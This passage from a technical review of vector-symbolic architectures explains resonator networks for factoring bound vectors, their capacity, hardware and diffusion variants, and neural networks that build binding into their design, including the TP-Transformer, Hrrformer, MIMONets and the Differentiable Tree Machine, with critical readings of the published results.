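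However, the number of dimensions N may have to grow steeply. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound requires N to grow as n⁴/ε² to keep the error below a fixed ε for every pair of records, or as n²/ε² for one given pair. Thomas and colleagues consider this a problem for data with many features. The requirement is strict partly because ε stays fixed while typical distances grow with n. If the permitted error grows in proportion to n, N has to grow only as n² for all pairs and not at all for one pair, again ignoring the logarithmic factor.

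An alternative is to multiply the data by a random matrix and keep only the signs. The share of signs that differ between two records then estimates the angle between them, with an error that doesn't depend on n. But the result has no separate roles to unbind.

Similar values are also easy to confuse, just as related words are. For example, in a codebook that covers 0 to 100 degrees in one-degree steps, the vectors for neighbouring temperatures might have a cosine of 0.99. In a sum of 35 bound pairs with 10,000 components, a temperature one degree off then outscores the correct one about 12 percent of the time, and a temperature ten degrees off does so about 0.008 percent of the time. If the temperatures had unrelated vectors, errors would be extremely rare at this load, but an error could be of any size.

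In a plain set, similarity also distorts the scores. Suppose a set holds ten animals whose vectors have a cosine of 0.3 with one another and with an eleventh animal. A member scores about 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, but the absent animal scores 10 × 0.3 = 3. Crosstalk from similarity grows with M, and extra dimensions don't reduce it, whereas random crosstalk grows with √M and shrinks as N increases.

Binding each animal to its own random role solves this problem, because after unbinding, the other animals' vectors no longer resemble anything in the codebook. The roles must be unrelated, though. If they overlap, unbinding one role also partly recovers the fillers bound to the others, as in self-addressing unbinding.

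Kleyko and colleagues tested their decoders only with random codebooks and expect correlated ones to be harder to decode. But if a decoder subtracts each item it decodes, mistaking a value for a close neighbor should leave little crosstalk. For example, subtracting the vector for 21 degrees instead of 20 still removes 98 percent of the crosstalk variance from that item.

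## Resonator networks: recovering the factors of a bound vector

The decoders described so far all know what to unbind. But suppose a system has only the product

z = a ∘ b ∘ c

where a is one of 100 known colours, b one of 100 shapes and c one of 100 positions, all with random ±1 vectors. Recovering the colour by unbinding requires the shape and the position, and each of those requires the other two factors. Comparing z with the codebooks doesn't help, because a product is unlike its parts. Partly right guesses don't help either, since a combination with two correct factors out of three is as unlike z as one with none.

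The three codebooks allow 100³, or a million, combinations. With N = 10,000, a table of all the products would take 1.25 gigabytes at one bit per component, and a fourth codebook would raise that to 125 gigabytes. Earlier VSA systems mostly avoided the problem by keeping their structures shallow, or tried every combination. Frady, Kent and colleagues proposed a faster method, the resonator network, in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020).

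### The algorithm

The network keeps an estimate of each factor, written â, b̂ and ĉ. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the colour vectors, and Aᵀ its transpose.

1. Add up each codebook and take the signs. This gives three starting estimates, each about equally similar to every entry in its codebook.
2. Unbind the shape and position estimates from the product, which gives z ∘ b̂ ∘ ĉ. If both estimates were right, this would be exactly a.
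3. Take the dot product of the result with every colour, then add up the colours using these numbers as weights.
4. Take the signs of the weighted sum. This is the new colour estimate.
5. Update the shape and the position in the same way, always using the newest estimates, and repeat the round until nothing changes.
6. Replace each estimate with the nearest entry in its codebook.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

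â ← sgn(A Aᵀ(z ∘ b̂ ∘ ĉ))

A small example has nine components and three entries per codebook, so there are 27 combinations.

| Colours | Shapes | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| red: + − + + − + − − + | square: − − + − + + + − + | left: + + − − − + + − + |
| blue: − + − − + + − − + | circle: − + − + + − + − + | middle: − + − + − − + + + |
| green: − + + + − − + − + | triangle: − + − − − + − − − | right: − + − − + + + − − |

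The product for a red square on the left is − + − + + + − − +. The starting estimates are − + + + − + − − + for the colour, − + − − + + + − + for the shape and − + − − − + + − + for the position.

| Update | Dot products with the codebook | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | red 3, blue 5, green 3 | same as before |
| Shape | square 7, circle 3, triangle 1 | square |
| Position | left 5, middle 1, right 3 | left |
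| Colour | red 9, blue −1, green 1 | red |

Blue, the wrong colour, has the highest score at first. A decoder that picked the best match at this point would choose it, but the network keeps a mixture of all three colours. In the second update, the weight of "square" exceeds the other two weights combined, so the signs of the weighted sum match those of "square". The same happens with "left". Unbinding "square" and "left" from z then gives exactly "red", the correct colour.

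### Searching with sums

With 100 entries per codebook, the network searches many more combinations at once. Binding distributes over addition, so binding the sum of all shapes to the sum of all positions gives the sum of all 10,000 shape–position pairs. Unbinding this sum from z gives 10,000 terms, one of which is the right colour while the rest are crosstalk.

The right colour's score is on average √(10,000/10,000), or one standard deviation, above a wrong colour's, by the sensitivity law for sums with N = 10,000. Rounding the two sums to signs reduces this gap to about 0.64 standard deviations. Clean-up would usually return a wrong colour at this point. The weighted sum still tends to favour the right colour slightly, and a better colour estimate reduces the crosstalk in the next shape and position estimates.

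In simulations by Frady and colleagues, the estimates of the factors jumped around at first, then all settled at nearly the same moment. The network is named for this sudden "resonance".

One round takes 300 comparisons with codebook entries and about as much work again for the weighted sums. Trying every combination takes up to a million comparisons.

### Capacity compared with optimization methods

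Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019), in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization*, measured how large a problem the network can solve. They defined operational capacity as the largest number of combinations for which a method gets at least 99 percent of the factors right. They limited the resonator to one round per thousand combinations. This limit is looser than it sounds, since 1,000 rounds on the million-combination problem would take 300,000 comparisons plus the weighted sums. Within capacity, the network usually finished long before reaching the limit.

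They compared the resonator with six other algorithms. These also represent each factor as a weighted sum of its codebook, but adjust the weights to reduce an explicit measure of the mismatch between z and the product of the estimates. One of them, alternating least squares, finds the best weights for one factor while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next. Four others follow the gradient in different ways, and the sixth, map seeking circuits, comes from work on vision.

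For three factors, the resonator's capacity was about a hundred times that of the competing methods, even though Kent's team had tuned those methods' settings and set no limit on their rounds. In a speed test with N = 1,500 and 64,000 combinations, the resonator solved every problem, while the three other methods in that test each solved about 70 percent.

The resonator's capacity grew roughly with the square of the dimension. For three equally large codebooks, the fitted curve is

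combinations ≈ 2.002N² − 3,549N + 1,230,000

According to this curve, the million-combination problem needs about 1,700 components. With 10,000 components, the network could handle about 166 million combinations, or three codebooks of 550 entries. When N is large, doubling it quadruples the number of combinations but makes each of three codebooks only about 59 percent larger. Capacity was highest for three or four factors and fell as the number rose to seven. It also fell, sometimes sharply, when one codebook was ten or twenty times larger than another. Kent and colleagues fitted the quadratic law to simulations and could not derive it.

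Kent's team offers an explanation for the resonator's advantage. Suppose a method arrives at a wrong combination. Unbinding then gives an essentially random vector, so the resonator's next update changes each sign with a chance of about one half, and a factor's estimate stays the same with a chance of only 2^(−N). Under projected gradient descent, one of the rivals, a wrong entry stays in place with a chance of 1/D. The rivals therefore have many more wrong answers to get stuck on. This calculation treats wrong combinations as random, whereas a real search may visit some more than others. But simulations of two rivals supported the explanation. When the team pushed the starting weights slightly towards a wrong entry, the search often ended at a wrong answer.

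### A measurement with optical vectors

Iwata, Srisuthep and Sunada (2026), in *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder*, found slower growth, with a capacity of about 10.9·N^1.56 for three factors (they write D for the dimension N). They sent laser light through a diffuser, converted the resulting speckle patterns into ±1 vectors, and then ran the resonator algorithm on those vectors. Ideal random vectors gave 14.5·N^1.53. The two fitted capacities stayed within about 10 percent of each other, which shows that the optical vectors are random enough for factorization.

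The result from Iwata's team doesn't contradict the quadratic law, because they defined capacity differently. They allowed each search six attempts of up to 80 rounds, and defined capacity as the number of combinations at which half the searches succeeded. At N = 10,000 their formula gives about 19 million combinations, far below the 166 million from Kent's curve, even though Kent's standard of accuracy is stricter. The limit on rounds is a likely reason, since Kent's limit rises with the size of the problem and would be 166,000 rounds here.

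About 15 percent of the searches by Iwata and colleagues failed even on very easy problems, which they attribute to the limit of six attempts. The underlying cause may be that reversing every sign in two of the factors leaves the product unchanged, so (−a) ∘ (−b) ∘ c is also z. With three factors, there are four such versions, including the original. If each attempt found one of them at random and only the original counted, the chance of success within six attempts would be 1 − (3/4)⁶, or about 82 percent. Kent's team avoided this problem by ignoring the sign of the similarity when they looked up the final entries.

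### Searches that never settle

There is no proof that a resonator network will reach an answer. The closely related Hopfield network, a memory that cleans up its state by repeated updates, must eventually settle because its energy never rises. In a resonator, each estimate depends on the others instead of on itself, and nobody has found a quantity that always falls. Kent and colleagues tried many changes that would guarantee convergence, but all of them made the network worse at factoring.

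A search can get caught in a cycle, where the estimates return to an earlier state after a few rounds. Because the algorithm is deterministic, it then repeats the same states forever. It can also wander for a very long time without repeating a state.

Well below capacity, nearly every search settles on the right answer. As the number of combinations grows, more searches fail to settle, but those that do are still right. On much larger problems, searches settle on wrong answers or fall into cycles. Well below capacity, the network often found the right factors even after 30 percent of the signs in z had been flipped.

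Failures are easy to detect by binding the three recovered entries together and comparing the result with z, which takes a single comparison. If the answer is wrong, the system can try again, but it needs a different start because the same one would lead to the same failure. For these starts, Iwata's team used codebook sums in which each entry had a random sign. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of R attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R. With p = 0.5, six attempts give a 98 percent chance of success.

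### Using the noise in hardware

Random noise can also break a cycle. Langenegger, Karunaratne and colleagues (2022), in *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations*, got this noise from the hardware. They stored the codebook in two chips of phase-change memory, whose cells have adjustable electrical conductance. When voltages are applied to a chip, the currents through its cells add up to the required dot products, all computed at once. The conductances are slightly imprecise and fluctuate, which makes every result noisy. The team also added a threshold that sets weak similarity scores to zero before the weighted sum.

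They tested three codebooks of 256 entries each, which allow 16.8 million combinations, using vectors with only 256 components. An ordinary resonator would need about 3,800 components for that many combinations, according to Kent's curve.

| System | Products factored correctly | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resonator | 0% | – |
| Digital design with the threshold, no noise | 95.76% | 3,802 |
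| Memory chips with threshold and noise | 99.71% | 3,312 |

Most of the improvement comes from the threshold, and noise adds about four percentage points. But in a separate simulation of the memory chips, removing the noise cut accuracy to 25.4 percent. Langenegger and colleagues attribute both results to cycles and do not explain why they differ so much. The reason may be that settings chosen for noisy chips work badly without noise. Accuracy stayed at its peak over a fourfold range of noise levels, and the real chips were well inside that range.

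The 3,312 rounds take about 2.5 million comparisons, or 15 percent of what an exhaustive search would need. The memory saving is much larger, because the system stores a few hundred vectors instead of 16.8 million. In simulations with more components, the improved method handled problems at least 100,000 times larger than the ordinary resonator could. The team estimates that a purpose-built chip would use about a twelfth of the energy of a comparable digital design. *H3DFact* (2024) proposes a three-dimensional chip for the same kind of search.

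### Trees, numbers and scenes

Finding where an item is in a structure requires factorization. If a tree's vector binds each word to the path that leads to it, unbinding the path gives the word, but unbinding the word gives the path as a single product. Frady and colleagues demonstrated this with a tree five levels deep. Their network used one estimate per level, each with a codebook of three entries: left, right and stop. Binding with "stop", a vector of ones, changes nothing, so the same network can handle shorter paths. The example illustrates the method on an easy search, with only 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

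The same approach can decode numbers. Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!*, represent an integer by its remainders after division by several numbers, and bind together the vectors for those remainders. With the divisors 3, 5 and 7, for example, 23 has the remainders 2, 3 and 2. Fifteen codebook vectors then distinguish 105 integers, and binding the vectors of two integers gives the vector for their sum. Hanley and colleagues use a resonator to convert the resulting vector back into an integer. *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations* (2022) applies resonators to a harder problem, finding the factors of an integer.

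A scene with several objects is a sum of products, such as

red ∘ square ∘ left + blue ∘ circle ∘ right

Each product in the sum is a valid answer, and the resonator usually settles on one. The system then subtracts that product, resets the estimates and searches for the next. The network recovers each object's attributes together, so the binding problem doesn't recur.

Frady and colleagues tested this on images of one to three handwritten digits in seven colours and nine positions, which allow 630 possible objects and about 250 million possible scenes. They trained an ordinary neural network on 100,000 images to output the scene's 500-component vector, which a resonator then decoded. With exact scene vectors, the resonator made no errors. The trained network's vectors were less accurate, especially for scenes with more digits, but the resonator could correct considerable errors. The experiment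 shows that the network and resonator work together, but it doesn't show that the task needs a resonator, because a direct comparison with all 630 object vectors would also have been practical.

The same is true of the image test by Langenegger's team. Their memory chips correctly decoded 99.42 percent of 1,000 images from a visual reasoning dataset, but each image showed a single object with one of 1,200 possible combinations of attributes.

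### Softmax and diffusion

Several newer methods change how the network combines codebook entries. A modern Hopfield network, which is closely related to attention in transformers, replaces the weights in step 3 with their softmax. This function exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to 1, so the best matches dominate:

â ← A softmax(β Aᵀ(z ∘ b̂ ∘ ĉ))

A larger β makes the choice sharper. The sign function is no longer necessary.

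McDonald, Brazeau and Seeley (2026), in *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners*, compared the two methods on a robot arm with three segments. They encoded positions in FHRR so that binding two vectors adds the positions they represent. The end of the arm is at the sum of its segments' displacements, so factoring the vector of a target point gives an angle for each segment. The codebooks had 19, 23 and 29 angles, giving 12,673 combinations.

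On 100 random targets, the resonator found an acceptable solution on the first attempt 14 percent of the time and needed 15.0 attempts on average. The softmax version succeeded on the first attempt 10 percent of the time and needed 31.6 on average, because it tended to jump between solutions. Both success rates are low for such a small search, but the task differs from the standard one because neighbouring angles have similar vectors and the target need not be an exact product of codebook entries. Both methods eventually placed the arm about equally close to the target.

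In *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition*, Yeung, Zakeri and colleagues (2026) replace each Hopfield-like memory with a diffusion model, which produces data by removing noise in many small steps. A neural network normally learns how to remove the noise, but here the only valid data are the codebook entries, so an exact formula gives each step. One diffusion process runs for each factor, and an extra term at every step pulls the product of the estimates towards z. The softmax resonator is a special case with very coarse steps.

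With 1,000 components and 100 rounds, the diffusion method had about twice the resonator's capacity, and 5.38 times its capacity for five factors. Yeung and colleagues also tested both methods on products with random noise added to imitate the other products in a sum. The table shows the percentage of factors each method recovered when there were 10,000 combinations.

| Factors | Products in the sum | Resonator | Softmax resonator | Diffusion |
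|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 99.5 | 73.5 | 99.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 79.5 | 35.1 | 88.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 25.6 | 10.7 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 64.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 44.5 |

With four factors, each codebook has ten entries, so guessing would get 10 percent of the factors right. The resonator does barely better when the sum contains eight products.

The advantage in capacity is modest by comparison. If capacity grows with the square of N, a resonator can double it with about 41 percent more components. Yeung's team also tuned the diffusion method for the limit of 100 rounds. They did not compare it with a resonator that has a threshold and noise, the version with which Langenegger's team achieved their much larger gains.

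### Avoiding the search

A designer who controls the encoding can make the search unnecessary. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FactorHD*, add a fixed label to each factor before binding:

z = (colour + a) ∘ (shape + b) ∘ (position + c)

Multiplying out gives eight terms, one of which is a ∘ shape ∘ position. Unbinding the two known labels turns this term into a, which an ordinary clean-up among 100 colours finds. The other seven terms are crosstalk. With 1,000 components, the sensitivity is √(1,000/8), or about 11, so errors are extremely rare.

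Zhou and colleagues report that this method was about 5,667 times faster than existing methods for a billion combinations. But the number of terms doubles with each additional factor. Ten factors give 1,024 terms, and with 1,000 components the sensitivity falls to about 1, too low for a reliable reading. The method also can't factor a plain product such as a ∘ b ∘ c, because it contains no labels to unbind.

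## Neural networks with binding built in

When Frady and colleagues decoded images of handwritten digits, a trained network produced the scene vector and a resonator then separated it into its factors. Binding can also be a step inside the network, or part of the error that training reduces. Tensor products, convolution and component-wise multiplication all have simple derivatives, so a network with a binding step can still be trained by backpropagation. Some designers built binding in to save computation, and others to help networks apply what they have learned to new combinations of familiar parts. The best-known designs date from 2019 to 2024 and were compared with the standard networks of those years.

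### A role vector for each attention head

An ordinary attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, v̄ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. In *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) introduced the TP-Transformer, which gives each head another learned matrix that computes a role vector rᵢ from the stream of the receiving token i. The head then outputs v̄ᵢ ∘ rᵢ, using component-wise multiplication for binding because a full tensor product would have taken too much computation. Each of a layer's eight heads adds one bound pair to the sum. The network learns the roles along with its other parameters, without being given meanings for them.

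The argument for the extra vector uses expressions such as (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b). Suppose one attention layer copies information about b to the token a, and information about d to the token c. If the next layer adds up a and c, the sum contains all four letters but doesn't show whether b came through a or c, so both expressions give the same result. In the TP-Transformer, the head multiplies b's contribution by a role computed at a, and d's contribution by a role computed at c, so the two sums differ. This argument uses a single head and leaves out the feed-forward layers. Schlag and colleagues accept that a standard transformer could separate the expressions with other heads or nonlinear steps, but doubt that it would do so cleanly.

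They trained both kinds of model on 120 million problems from the Mathematics Dataset, which range from arithmetic to calculus and are written as strings of characters. An answer counts as correct only if every character is right.

| Model | Weights | Ordinary test problems | Extrapolation problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 44.2 million | 79.54% | 53.28% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.92% | 54.67% |
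| TP-Transformer, slightly narrower | 43.0 million | 80.52% | 52.04% |
| TP-Transformer, small feed-forward layers | 30.0 million | 79.02% | 54.71% |

The full TP-Transformer has 11 percent more weights than the baseline. At nearly equal size, its advantage on ordinary problems shrinks to about one point, and it scores about one point lower on extrapolation. The smallest version is more encouraging, since it nearly matches the baseline with a third fewer weights. But the results include no measure of variation between training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

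Training time matters at least as much as binding. Doubling the TP-Transformer's training to two million steps raised its score to at least 84.24 percent, a gain about as large as the one from binding. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports a much wider gap on mixed arithmetic, with the TP-Transformer at 83 percent and the standard transformer at 61, but the TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million steps and the standard transformer for only 700,000.

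The learned roles turned out to be meaningful. Schlag and colleagues grouped the role vectors from one head into 20 clusters and found that digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into different clusters. In a fraction of fractions, a number in the denominator of a denominator fell into a numerator cluster, which is correct because dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its inverse.

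### Training through circular convolution

Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, found that networks trained through ordinary HRR operations did no better than random guessing, although HRR seems well suited to neural networks because it keeps the number of dimensions fixed. The networks failed because the vectors' frequency components differ in size, which makes both exact and approximate unbinding unreliable.

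Their remedy is to project each vector x onto one whose frequency components all have size 1:

π(x) = F⁻¹(F(x) / |F(x)|)

Here F is the Fourier transform, and the division applies to each frequency component separately. This projection makes unbinding a single pair exact. In a test with 256 components, queries returned values near 1 for stored pairs and near 0 for absent ones, even with 1,024 pairs in the sum. These values are presumably averages, because the crosstalk from the other 1,023 random pairs still has a standard deviation of about 2.

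Ganesan and colleagues tested the method on tagging documents with labels from very long lists. A standard network needs one output unit per label. Theirs outputs a single vector of 400 or 3,000 components. Each label has a fixed random vector, and two further vectors, p and m, stand for "present" and "missing". The ideal output is

s = p ∘ (sum of the labels that apply) + m ∘ (sum of the labels that don't)

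Training the network to reproduce s exactly failed because it required the network to fit the crosstalk. The successful version instead unbinds p from the output and rewards a high cosine with each correct label, then unbinds m and penalises any similarity to the sum of the correct labels. Training updates only the network's weights. Updating the label vectors as well made no significant difference.

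Replacing only the output layer of a fully connected network with the holographic one made the top-ranked label correct more often on six of eight datasets. On a dataset with about 200,000 labels, the share of correct top labels rose from 21.8 to 44.9 percent. On one with 670,000 labels, it fell from 34.6 to 19.9 percent, and scores that give more weight to rare labels usually got worse. On the six datasets for which Ganesan's team reported sizes, the output layer had 59 to more than 99 percent fewer weights. A plain sum of random label vectors would also shrink the output layer, and the comparison doesn't show how much binding to p and m adds.

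### Attention through one memory vector

Standard attention compares every query with every key, so its cost grows with the square of the number of tokens, T. Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023), in *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations*, reduced this to growth in proportion to T by binding each key to its value and adding up the pairs:

β = k₁ ∘ v₁ + k₂ ∘ v₂ + … + k_T ∘ v_T

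For each token t, the Hrrformer unbinds the query q_t from β and computes the cosine between the result and the token's value v_t. A softmax turns the cosines for all tokens into weights w_t, and the output for token t is w_t v_t. Training sets the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, but the binding operation is fixed.

A standard attention head gives each token a mixture of other tokens' values, but the Hrrformer only scales each token's own value up or down, as Menet, Hersche and colleagues point out in *MIMONets* (2023). The vector retrieved from β only sets the weights. When Alam and colleagues used it directly as the output, accuracy fell to chance. The sensitivity law suggests why. In their malware tests, each head had 32 components to hold up to 131,072 pairs. With random vectors, the sensitivity would be √(32/131,072), or 1/64, which is far too low to identify any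 single value.

On five tasks from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long sequences, the Hrrformer averaged 60.83 percent, against 54.39 for the published standard transformer. It also needed 20 passes through the data instead of 200. But the published baselines were weak. When Menet and colleagues retrained the Performer, a transformer that approximates attention with less computation, its average rose from 51.41 to 60.04 percent, close to the Hrrformer's. The evidence that the Hrrformer reduces computation is stronger. In malware detection, it reached 91.03 percent on files cut to 16,384 bytes, the best result in the comparison, while the standard transformer ran out of memory at half that length.

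Yeung and colleagues tried a similar replacement in a language model. They built an attention mechanism from the binding operation of their generalized HRR and report that the resulting model outperformed a standard transformer.

### Several inputs in one pass

MIMONets use binding to keep unrelated inputs apart while one network processes them together. In the version for images, the first layer processes each image separately. The network then binds each image's features to a random key by circular convolution, adds the results, and passes the sum through the remaining layers once. A separate learned matrix for each input then extracts that input's result, which goes to a shared classifier.

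If the network were linear, its output for the sum of the bound images would equal the sum of its outputs for each one, and unbinding would work as usual, but nonlinear layers mix the images. Menet and colleagues therefore penalised weights that change the dot products between vectors and chose an activation function that can stay close to linear, so that the bound images remain nearly perpendicular from layer to layer.

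On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the baseline network scored 81.62 percent, or 82.38 with the same penalty on its weights. The version with binding scored 83.19 percent with one image at a time, 82.30 with two and 78.44 with four. Processing two images together halved the computation per image with almost no loss of accuracy, while processing four cut it to a quarter but lowered accuracy by about four points.

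Standard attention can't process inputs this way because it reduces each pair of tokens to a single score, which mixes the inputs together. Menet and colleagues instead used the Performer, which can keep them separate. A wide version averaged 60.93 percent on the Long Range Arena tasks, falling to 59.86 percent with two inputs and 57.50 percent with four. On a task that requires recalling associated items, their model got 96.52 percent right with two inputs. DataMUX, an earlier method that combined inputs in standard attention, got 20.04 percent.

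### Solving visual puzzles with bound vectors

In Raven's progressive matrices, an intelligence test, eight panels of shapes follow hidden rules and the solver chooses the ninth from eight candidates. In *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) trained an image network to describe each panel as a VSA vector. Each object's vector is the product of four vectors, for its position, colour, size and type, and the panel's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors. A fixed dictionary lists all 22 × 10 × 6 × 5 = 6,600 possible products, each with 512 components.

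The reasoning stage has no trainable weights. It represents a number v by binding a base vector e to itself until the product has v factors, written eᵛ. Binding two of these vectors adds their numbers, as in e² ∘ e³ = e⁵. To test whether the third panel in a row contains as many objects as the first two together, the system binds the vectors for the first two counts and compares the result with the vector for the third. When the image network's output leaves a count uncertain, the system uses a weighted sum of the vectors for the possible counts, so one binding covers every combination of counts.

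Under another rule, the same three values appear in every row in a different order. Since the binding is commutative, the product of the three vectors is the same for each row, and one comparison of products tests the rule. Listing every possible case for positions in a three-by-three grid would take more than 260 million entries. Given the correct attributes, the VSA stage took 63 minutes on 2,000 such puzzles and was nearly as accurate as an exhaustive symbolic search, which took 10.7 days. On puzzles with a two-by-two grid, however, the VSA stage took 12.6 minutes and the exhaustive search took only 1.1 minutes.

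| System | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| VSA system | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| SCL, a neural network | 87.2% | 84.3% |
| PrAE, a neural network with symbolic search | 60.3% | 71.1% |

The lead of almost four points on I-RAVEN is more informative than the result on RAVEN, because I-RAVEN corrects a flaw that lets a solver guess from the candidate answers alone. The lead doesn't measure the benefit of binding alone, because the designers also supplied the rules, and training used labels showing which rule applied to each attribute. *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (2024) describes a way to learn the rules instead.

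### Tree operations as matrices

*Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Differentiable Tree Machine, which keeps its data in tensor product representations throughout. It uses three operations from the programming language Lisp: "car" extracts the left branch of a tree, "cdr" extracts the right branch, and "cons" joins two trees under a new root.

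Every possible position in a tree, up to a fixed depth, has its own role vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. If 0 means left and 1 means right, the tree for "cats chase dogs" is

T = cats ⊗ r₀ + chase ⊗ r₁₀ + dogs ⊗ r₁₁

Extracting the right branch means deleting everything outside it and moving everything inside it up one level. The following matrix does both when it multiplies the role in each pair:

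D₁ = Σₓ rₓ r₁ₓᵀ

Here x runs over the paths from the root, including the empty path. Since the roles are perpendicular, multiplying r₁ₓᵀ by a role gives 1 if the role is r₁ₓ and 0 otherwise. D₁ therefore turns r₁₀ into r₀, r₁₁ into r₁, and r₀ into zero. Applying D₁ to T leaves chase ⊗ r₀ + dogs ⊗ r₁, the tree for "chase dogs". The matrix for car is the same with 0 in place of 1. Cons uses the transposed matrices to push two trees down one level, then adds s ⊗ r_root to put a symbol s at the new root.

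Because the operations are linear, the machine can perform a weighted mixture of them:

w₁ car(T₁) + w₂ cdr(T₂) + w₃ (cons(T₃, T₄) + s ⊗ r_root)

The three weights add up to 1, and each argument T₁ to T₄ is itself a weighted mixture of the trees in memory. At every step, a transformer layer sets all the weights and the symbol s, and the machine stores the result as a new tree. The last tree is the answer. The matrices are fixed, so training adjusts only how the machine sets the weights and s. The designer has to set the number of steps in advance, and a follow-up paper, *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024), gives it as 12 to 28.

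Early in training the machine blends heavily, but it ends up using one operation and one tree at a time, so a person can read its steps as a program. For example, it turns "cats chase dogs" into the logical form chase(cats, dogs) in six steps: extracting "cats", extracting "chase dogs", splitting that into "chase" and "dogs" (two steps), joining "cats" with "dogs", and putting "chase" in front. The machine also learns to insert words such as "was" and "by", which none of the three operations seems to allow. It takes the right branch of a tree without one, which gives an empty tree, and then uses cons to put a new word above two empty branches.

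Soulos and colleagues trained the machine on 10,000 computer-generated examples of each of four tasks. Three tasks involve converting sentences to or from logical form. The fourth, CAR-CDR-SEQ, requires carrying out a sequence of extractions specified by a single code word. One test set contained adjectives that never occurred in training, and another contained longer strings of adjectives that filled new positions in the tree. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

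| Task and test | Tree machine | Best of four baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence tasks, ordinary examples | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence tasks, new adjectives | 100% | 0% |
| Sentence tasks, new tree positions | 100% | 10–19% |
| CAR-CDR-SEQ, ordinary examples | 95% | 100% |
| CAR-CDR-SEQ, new adjectives | 94% | 66% |
| CAR-CDR-SEQ, new tree positions | 93% | 74% |

The baselines were a transformer, an LSTM (an older network that reads one word at a time), and a tree-structured version of each.

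### Storing only the filled positions

The number of possible positions doubles with each level of depth, and the original machine needed a role dimension for each position. In *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024) stored only the filled positions, labeling each with a whole number and attaching a word vector. The root is 1. In binary, each number has a leading 1 followed by the steps of the path, read from right to left, with 0 for left and 1 for right. "Cats" is therefore at 10 (2), "chase" at 101 (5) and "dogs" at 111 (7). To extract the right branch, the machine keeps the odd numbers except 1 and drops their last binary digit. "Chase" moves to 10 and "dogs" to 11, as they would have under the matrix D₁.

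The new version also replaced the large matrix that had compressed each tree for the transformer. Together, these changes cut the number of weights from 72 million to 1 million and made the machine about 13 times faster, with no loss of accuracy on the only sentence task used for comparison. The new version can also take plain text as input by treating each word as a tree with one node.

This allowed broader tests. The network translates simple artificial commands into sequences of actions in SCAN, small programs between two languages in FOR2LAM, and real English questions into database queries in GeoQuery. The scores are the best of five runs.

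| Test | Standard transformer | Sparse tree machine |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, ordinary examples | 100% | 100% |
| SCAN, word never seen in training | 0% | 99% |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 7% | 75% |
| SCAN, new sentence templates | 100% | 95% |
| SCAN, familiar words in very different combinations | 2% | 3% |
| FOR2LAM, new variable name | 3% | 61% |
| GeoQuery, ordinary examples | 88% | 73% |
| GeoQuery, longer sequences | 26% | 20% |
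| GeoQuery, new templates | 79% | 20% |

### Does built-in binding make networks generalize?

The designers' argument starts from the idea behind Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity, that someone who can handle a part in one place should be able to handle it anywhere. Binding makes this easy because an operation on roles moves any filler without having to recognise it. The six-step program for "cats chase dogs" works just as well with a word that is new to the machine. Standard networks don't reliably learn such operations from training alone, so the designers conclude that they should build them in.

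The tree machine's results support this and suggest that the operations matter more than the encoding. Two of the baselines in the 2023 tests also represented trees but processed them with ordinary neural layers, and they failed on new words and mostly failed on new positions. The zero scores on new words are weaker evidence than they seem, because a standard output layer has never produced the new word, and training has lowered that word's score on every example. A baseline that could copy words from its input might have done much better.

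One objection is that the designers supplied the structure that the networks were supposed to discover. When Soulos and colleagues had the network learn the tree matrices, accuracy on new adjectives stayed at 99 percent, but accuracy on new tree positions fell from 100 to 35 percent. On SCAN, the score of 75 percent on longer sequences required a hand-written parser to turn the target outputs into trees, and a generic layout scored only 6 percent. The designers reply that their operations are general, since car, cdr and cons can express any computation when combined with branching and an equality test. They add that the machine still has to learn which program to run. This reply is fair for new words, where the generic layout still scored 98 percent, but weaker for longer sequences, which required a parser written for that one task.

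Such a machine couldn't learn as a purely symbolic system, though Fodor and Pylyshyn might say it merely implements one. When Soulos and colleagues forced it to choose a single operation or a single tree at each step during training, accuracy fell below 10 percent. It needed mixtures of partially selected trees, which have no counterpart in ordinary symbol manipulation, to find the program.

Most of the successes also come from artificial data. On GeoQuery, the one test with natural questions, the tree machine did worse than the standard transformer on every split. Soulos and colleagues note that GeoQuery has only about 500 training examples and suggest that the machine might find the underlying structure with more data. That may be true, but learning from few examples is one of the main benefits built-in structure is supposed to bring.

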